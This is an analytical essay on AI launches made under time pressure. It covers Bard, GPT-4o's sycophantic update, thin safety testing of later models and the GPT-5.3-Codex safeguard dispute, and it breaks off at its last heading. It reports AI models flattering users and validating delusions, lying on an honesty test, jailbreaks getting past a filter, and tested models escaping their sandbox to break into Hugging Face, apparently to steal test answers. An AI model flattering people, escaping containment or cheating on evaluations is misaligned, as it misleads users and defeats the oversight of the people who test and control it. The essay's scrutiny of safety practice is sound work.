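As of December 2026, the claims about the launch remain allegations. In February, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The lawyers' breakdown of eight of these cases, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), shows that only five include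 wrongful death claims. A federal judge has separately allowed a case about a murder-suicide to proceed alongside a state one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. They too accuse the company of testing too little between releases. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count four new private suits in San Francisco, which the lawyers expect to join the coordinated cases. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on the families still pursuing their claims there.

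### Tests for catastrophe and harm to users

The tests that OpenAI compressed into one week measured whether GPT-4o could help people hack computers or make biological weapons, act by itself, or shift political opinions. The plaintiffs in these lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The tests were not designed to find those harms, and a model could score low in all four of OpenAI's categories and still cause them.

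OpenAI's red teamers covered self-harm and the risk of people treating the model as human. The system card's section on emotional reliance describes testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed benign but called for research into how such effects develop over longer periods. It did not give emotional reliance a risk rating, so no score for it could have stopped the launch.

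The plaintiffs could answer that a deadline that rushed one team probably rushed the others. The Raine lawyers say the rush cut short OpenAI's work on the Model Spec, its rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave, and left it contradictory. It required the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant. If OpenAI's records show that staff wanted to fix this conflict and ran out of time, the launch date would matter a great deal to the case. The Post's article doesn't help settle this, because it covers the preparedness team's tests, not the Model Spec.

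The dates also complicate the plaintiffs' case. Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death, and OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its launch. It soon withdrew one update, from April 2025, because it made the model too agreeable. In the Carrier case, Tech Justice Law and the other lawyers write that ChatGPT responded appropriately to Alice throughout 2024, which includes GPT-4o's first seven months, and they blame later updates for the change in its responses. They also object to a memory feature that OpenAI added in September 2024. If their account is right, the tests OpenAI ran before those changes matter more than the week of testing in May.

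### Would a longer test have changed the decision?

More testing time probably would not have changed the decision to launch GPT-4o. The model was faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo and much better with sound and images, but OpenAI found that it only matched the older model on English text and computer code. Since its abilities were roughly those of a model already on sale, it was unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold for catastrophic risk. The staff who complained expected it to pass, and three months later neither OpenAI nor the two outside labs had reported anything that would have blocked the launch.

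This conclusion is strongest for hacking and autonomy, where GPT-4o failed nearly all the difficult tasks. It is weaker for persuasion, because the model crossed a threshold, though a low one, and the published ratings don't show what OpenAI knew in May. Testers can also take weeks to find a dangerous ability, as one of GPT-4's testers recalled.

More time could have improved the review without changing its conclusion. METR and Apollo Research might have reported before the launch, and the SAG could have questioned the test results properly. OpenAI's leaders would then have had better grounds for the same decision. Their decision about GPT-4o was probably right, but they had set the launch date before the final tests began, and had agreed in April to launch another version if those tests went badly. To delay the launch, the preparedness team would have had to find, within one week, a problem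 serious enough to rule out both versions.

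## When have companies launched against their own reviewers' advice?

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 although two of its reviewers had reportedly recommended in writing against launching it. Their manager reportedly removed the recommendation. OpenAI had a vaguer warning before it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Some of its expert testers thought the model seemed off, but the company gave more weight to figures showing that users liked the update. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

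### The warnings about Bard

Google announced a chatbot named Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article. Google became less cautious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December its leaders had declared a "code red", according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg article based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

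Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that releasing AI was now the company's priority. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording the Times reviewed. She said Walker asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line."

Gennai's group, which was responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, had already documented several dangers of chatbots, including false information, emotional attachment and mass harassment. In December Gennai told the group that it might have to compromise so that products could come out faster. Google scored products in several categories before release. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

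Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

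Bloomberg saw screenshots of the testers' discussion, so employees almost certainly made these comments. But the comments are individual reactions and don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

### The risk evaluation of March 2023

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They believed it wasn't ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Their accounts also differ slightly, since Gennai could have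 overruled the reviewers without removing their recommendation from the document.

Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority, but did not mention the evaluation in his quoted remarks.

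In her quoted answers, Gennai doesn't deny removing the recommendation, and her email to the Times reads like a reason for doing so. She does dispute making Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was. Both sides could be partly right if she added new risks to the list while softening the wording of others. The original and revised documents would settle this, but neither is public.

If the senior leaders read only Gennai's version, they may have approved the launch without knowing that both reviewers opposed it. They probably knew that some employees opposed it, because thousands had seen the February message, but an angry post is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from the people assigned to review the product.

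### Bard as an "experiment"

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company used a waitlist, limited how much people could interact with the chatbot and kept it separate from the search engine. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the reviewers' concerns may have narrowed the launch even though they didn't stop it.

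Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if it was labeled an "experiment." In Gennai's account, the label also meant that the reviewers had no say in whether to launch. That is a poor reason to discard their recommendation, because even a limited release puts a product in front of the public.

Google probably didn't break its own rules. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an unnamed former employee, speaking about the later product Gemini, as saying that product teams could refuse tests reviewers asked for, which fits a voluntary system. Google had also set up a fast-track review named "Green Lane", according to a presentation the Times saw.

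Early tests by outsiders supported the reviewers' concern about accuracy. Two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported on tests in which Bard went along with a false narrative in 96 cases. It said the claim was disputed or gave contradicting information in only 18 of them. Google replied that Bard was still new and could give inaccurate or inappropriate answers. The testers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users got false answers or whether anyone was harmed.

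Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat the month before is a weaker example, because the Times doesn't report that any Microsoft reviewer formally recommended blocking it. Ethicists and other employees had warned in 2022 that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, according to Communications Today. Some staff thought putting a chatbot in a search engine was a particularly bad idea, and OpenAI had separately urged Microsoft to go slowly. Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, said experts from across the company had worked on Bing and had linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate. In March, after the launch, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things they could fix later.

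### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

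One of the changes affected reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give answers that score well. The scores already reflected qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings can reward agreement over honesty. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had limited flattery until then. In some cases, the memory feature made the flattery worse.

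AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and it saw risks for users' mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

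### What the tests measured

OpenAI put the update through several checks before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
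| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users of the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that for this test, OpenAI built many candidate versions and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred one of these, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

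This test was a bad way to detect flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both. The users' return rate had a similar weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because it praises them. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokeswoman, defended paying attention to the return rate on the grounds that it showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

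The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that A/B tests can shape a model even if its training ignores user retention. A developer keeps an update if it improves retention and discards it otherwise, much as reinforcement learning keeps changes that raise the score. Over many updates, this favours models that hold people's attention. The reasoning is sound, but a few release decisions a year probably shape a model much less than training does, since training makes a very large number of small changes to it.

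None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and sycophancy doesn't require one. OpenAI did measure other misbehaviour, such as deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress over time. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The Preparedness Framework would not have required a sycophancy test either, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

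OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy by then. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was working on a test but hadn't treated it as urgent.

### Who raised the alarm?

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific complaint from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH had seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack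 channel to discuss the sycophancy.

These accounts conflict, but both could be literally true. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the team may have discussed it on Slack without recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests. If so, OpenAI's account understates how well some of its employees understood the problem. The article doesn't date the Slack channel but places it before the decision to launch. The messages would show who had read the team's warning by then.

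In March, Sam Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails from people outside the company who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The emails concerned earlier versions, so they weren't evidence about HH, but they gave OpenAI a reason to take the testers' doubts seriously.

OpenAI says it had to choose between launching an update with good results and holding it back because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that doesn't show he decided alone.

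The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the staff's impressions, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks" (Willison 2025). The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Their comment that this update seemed slightly off should have counted for much more if they rarely complained than if they said the same about most updates.

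### How the rollback went

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
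- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy on its community forum, records.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published the longer account of its tests and its decision.

OpenAI quickly rolled back the update, but this only partly solved the problem. The restored version, a March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In its 2 May account, OpenAI said only that the earlier version gave "more balanced responses", which doesn't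 reveal that it was sycophantic too.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't sort the cases by model version, and HH was available for only about five days, so the cases can't be attributed to this update. Still, they suggest that sycophancy deserved more attention than OpenAI's review gave it. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

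### Can bad behaviour now block a launch?

It can under the rules that OpenAI announced in May 2025. The company said it would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or staff judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process
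- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse at telling users what it had and hadn't done and at asking permission before acting, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026). Geo News reported in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) that the company had confirmed the decision.

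However, that decision rested on test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had more such tests by then, including a new suite reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. The cancellation shows that measured misbehaviour can stop a launch, but not that OpenAI would hold back a model with good scores because its testers felt uneasy, as it also promised to do.

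The commercial pressure to favour popular versions has continued. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The investigation may reveal more about how such goals affect launches.

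### How to record a doubt so that it counts

Google's reviewers submitted their judgement and recommendation in writing before the launch, as reviewers are usually advised to do. This wasn't enough, because their manager could change the document before senior leaders decided. A reviewer's text should therefore reach the decision-makers unaltered, with any disagreement from the manager attached. If Gennai was right that some of the reviewers' assumptions were inaccurate, she could have explained this in a separate note.

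A company also needs to decide in advance whether its reviewers may recommend against a launch. Gennai thought this was not the reviewers' role for an experiment, while the two reviewers evidently thought it was. If Google had decided this beforehand, nobody could have cited the review's purpose as a reason to remove its conclusion.

OpenAI had a different problem. Its leaders knew that some testers had doubts, but they couldn't tell from "slightly off" what was wrong, how often it happened or whom it might hurt. A percentage from an A/B test is much easier to use in a decision, even if it measures the wrong thing. Staff could have tested the Model Behavior team's more specific complaint by, for example, giving HH and GG the same few dozen bad business plans and counting how often each version praised them. That would have taken little time, and it could have shown that the testers were mistaken.

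Companies also need a way to handle doubts that are hard to test before a launch. A written objection could hold up the launch until the person in charge answers it in writing. This would be more practical than letting any tester veto an update, which would block many good ones because people often dislike a change of tone at first. Under this rule, Google's leaders would have had to respond to the recommendation to block Bard, and OpenAI's would have had to explain why they trusted users' ratings over the judgment of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

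## Which later models came out after short testing or without a safety report?

OpenAI reportedly gave people only days to test o3, a model it released in April 2025. The same month it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model, and Elon Musk's xAI did the same with Grok 4. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that its own rules required.

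A company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, so a missing or late report does not show that no review took place. A published report also does not show that the review could have stopped the launch. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger risk when it carries out tasks by itself.

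### What testers said about o3

The claim about o3 comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before the launch. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days for evaluations, and that the tests had become less thorough.

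The story had eight sources, so it probably doesn't depend on one unhappy tester's account. At least one source was testing o3 at the time, but others may have been describing different models or repeating what colleagues told them. The article also compared those days of testing with GPT-4's six months, which weren't all spent on testing.

Some complaints were about what OpenAI tested, which may matter more than how long the testing took. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test snapshots instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. The GPT-4 snapshots had not been, though the o3 snapshots may have been.

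OpenAI had also promised to test its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning them on relevant material to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. This takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

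Within a week of the article, OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad that it had updated the document.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI credited automated tests with much of the time saved. Automation could reasonably explain faster evaluations, since a computer can run thousands of set questions overnight, but it doesn't explain the lack of fine-tuning results or give outside experts more time to explore a model.

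OpenAI reviewed o3 before releasing it. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) read the results and decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini, a smaller model launched with it, reached the High threshold in any category. The open question is whether the SAG had good enough evidence.

METR, which had also tested GPT-4o, gave some reason to doubt it. METR published its own evaluation of the two models on 16 April, the day they launched. It said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple agent scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, so its results were closer to a minimum than to a measure of what o3 could do. METR also thought that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough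 to manage the risk, however much time testers had.

### Testing times in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the best figures for a 2026 model. It names four outside organisations that tested the model, but doesn't give the number of days any of them had it.

| Model | Testers | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | "Just days" | Financial Times |
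| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "A relatively short time" | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | About 10 hours of manual red teaming; days of access not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Some analysis lasted tens of hours; days of access not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Irregular, a security company, and Apollo Research | Not given | OpenAI |
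| Earlier models with a new filter (December 2025 to January 2026) | Expert red teamers | 3,526 hours in total | OpenAI |

The last figure compares well with the 500 to 2,000 hours that outside experts probably spent on GPT-4, but these red teamers were mainly testing one safeguard, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks any that could help with a serious cyberattack. They tested it with older models, up to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the switch to GPT-5.3-Codex could change some results, though probably not by much.

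The red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a range of forbidden requests, and found six that worked on every example. In the other 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the filter failed to block something it should have. The UK institute then developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each forbidden request, the jailbreak succeeded at least once on 78 percent of them.

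OpenAI decided that the red teamers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" and that it would fix them later. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it would still be monitoring the accounts of people who used them. Combining protections this way is sensible, since no single filter stops everything. But readers of the system card can see only what the testers found, not which findings would have led OpenAI to postpone the launch.

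### Reports that came late or not at all

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card on 16 April; a fuller one on 28 April | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | No public reason known |

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and gave people outside the company access 22 days before publishing any model card and 34 days before publishing a detailed one. It said it had tested the model for safety before opening access, and that it would publish a card when the model was no longer "experimental", a word it had also used for Bard two years earlier. Waiting has some justification, because a developer may still change an experimental model and make its report out of date,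 but people were already using this one.

OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model was better than GPT-4o at coding and could take in much longer documents, but o3, which came out two days later with a system card, was more capable. A danger that GPT-4.1 posed would probably have shown up in o3's tests too. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a public web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. The scores covered areas such as harmful answers and jailbreaks, but they were not a full account of a safety review.

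OpenAI decides for itself which of its models are frontier models, which weakens its argument. The company could use the same reasoning for a model that was weaker overall than its best one but more dangerous in one area, such as hacking. A page or two explaining why GPT-4.1 needed no further tests would have let outsiders check the decision.

xAI's silence about Grok 4 was harder to defend, since it called the model the most intelligent in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the lack of a report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, there had been at least some review, but for six weeks the public had only his word for it. The card that xAI eventually published can't show whether anyone read the results before 9 July, or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

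### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the day it launched the model. The card is long and unusually frank, and the company's critics took most of their evidence from it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, including one in which it broke into simulated computer networks in 12 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough to count as High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

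Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, help for people who defend computer systems, and safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding what it can do. If such a model is also good at hacking, it might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

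To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to verify their identity. But the Midas Project complained that the safeguards against misalignment were missing.

OpenAI had already said in a system card note that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High rating in cybersecurity triggered these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and it promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework.

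In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes that Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the launch.

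OpenAI could have amended the framework in November 2025, when no launch depended on how the rule was interpreted. In that month's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". Instead, it waited until February and explained what the rule meant in the same document that reported how it had applied the rule.

The choice between the two readings matters because OpenAI could not have met the stricter one. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only by checking activity after it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report for internal use would require.

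### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models complete command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the result.

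The system card has evidence on both sides. The model solved none of Irregular's challenges that tested whether it could plan and carry out attacks with many stages. This supports OpenAI, since a model with strong long-range autonomy should have solved some of them. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's success in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US testers found that it kept making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the best results of any AI system on tests of how long a task it could complete.

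OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it cited a lack of evidence that the model had the ability, although its tests for autonomy were weaker. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to put the safeguards in place or delay the launch.

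A company has an interest in how it answers such questions. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did.

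GPT-5.3-Codex probably posed little practical danger. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model rarely acted against its instructions, and Apollo Research found low rates of deception. But Apollo also found that the model was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains weaken any safety argument based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was partly based on what GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

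### What California's law requires

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. It covers catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. The state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

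SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report each time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a frontier model in California today with no report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would break the law.

Developers can still argue about what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done more tests and that they confirmed the launch was safe.

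A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this model. The timing and the large jump in the score make that plausible, but Google might also have improved the score by letting the older model reason for longer. If Gallagher is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to the tests of the previous one.

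SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers this a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the technical standards. But it also lets a company protect itself by promising less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Gallagher calls much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose now, OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to follow its Preparedness Framework.

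### What the authorities have done since

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office is not known to have decided whether the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the law.

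The argument about misalignment safeguards returned in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and had switched off their usual refusals. The models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the closed test environment.

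Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The attack doesn't prove he had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and weaker model. But OpenAI had written in February that it needed to improve its protections for internal use before more capable systems arrived, and five months later they were still inadequate.

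SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law's incident rules cover only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and they exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.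 According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

These accusations resemble the Midas Project's from February, but the state is relying on different laws. The front page of its complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. A court could therefore rule that OpenAI broke its promises about testing without deciding whether the company needed more safeguards before launching GPT-5.3-Codex.

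### Is testing time a good measure?

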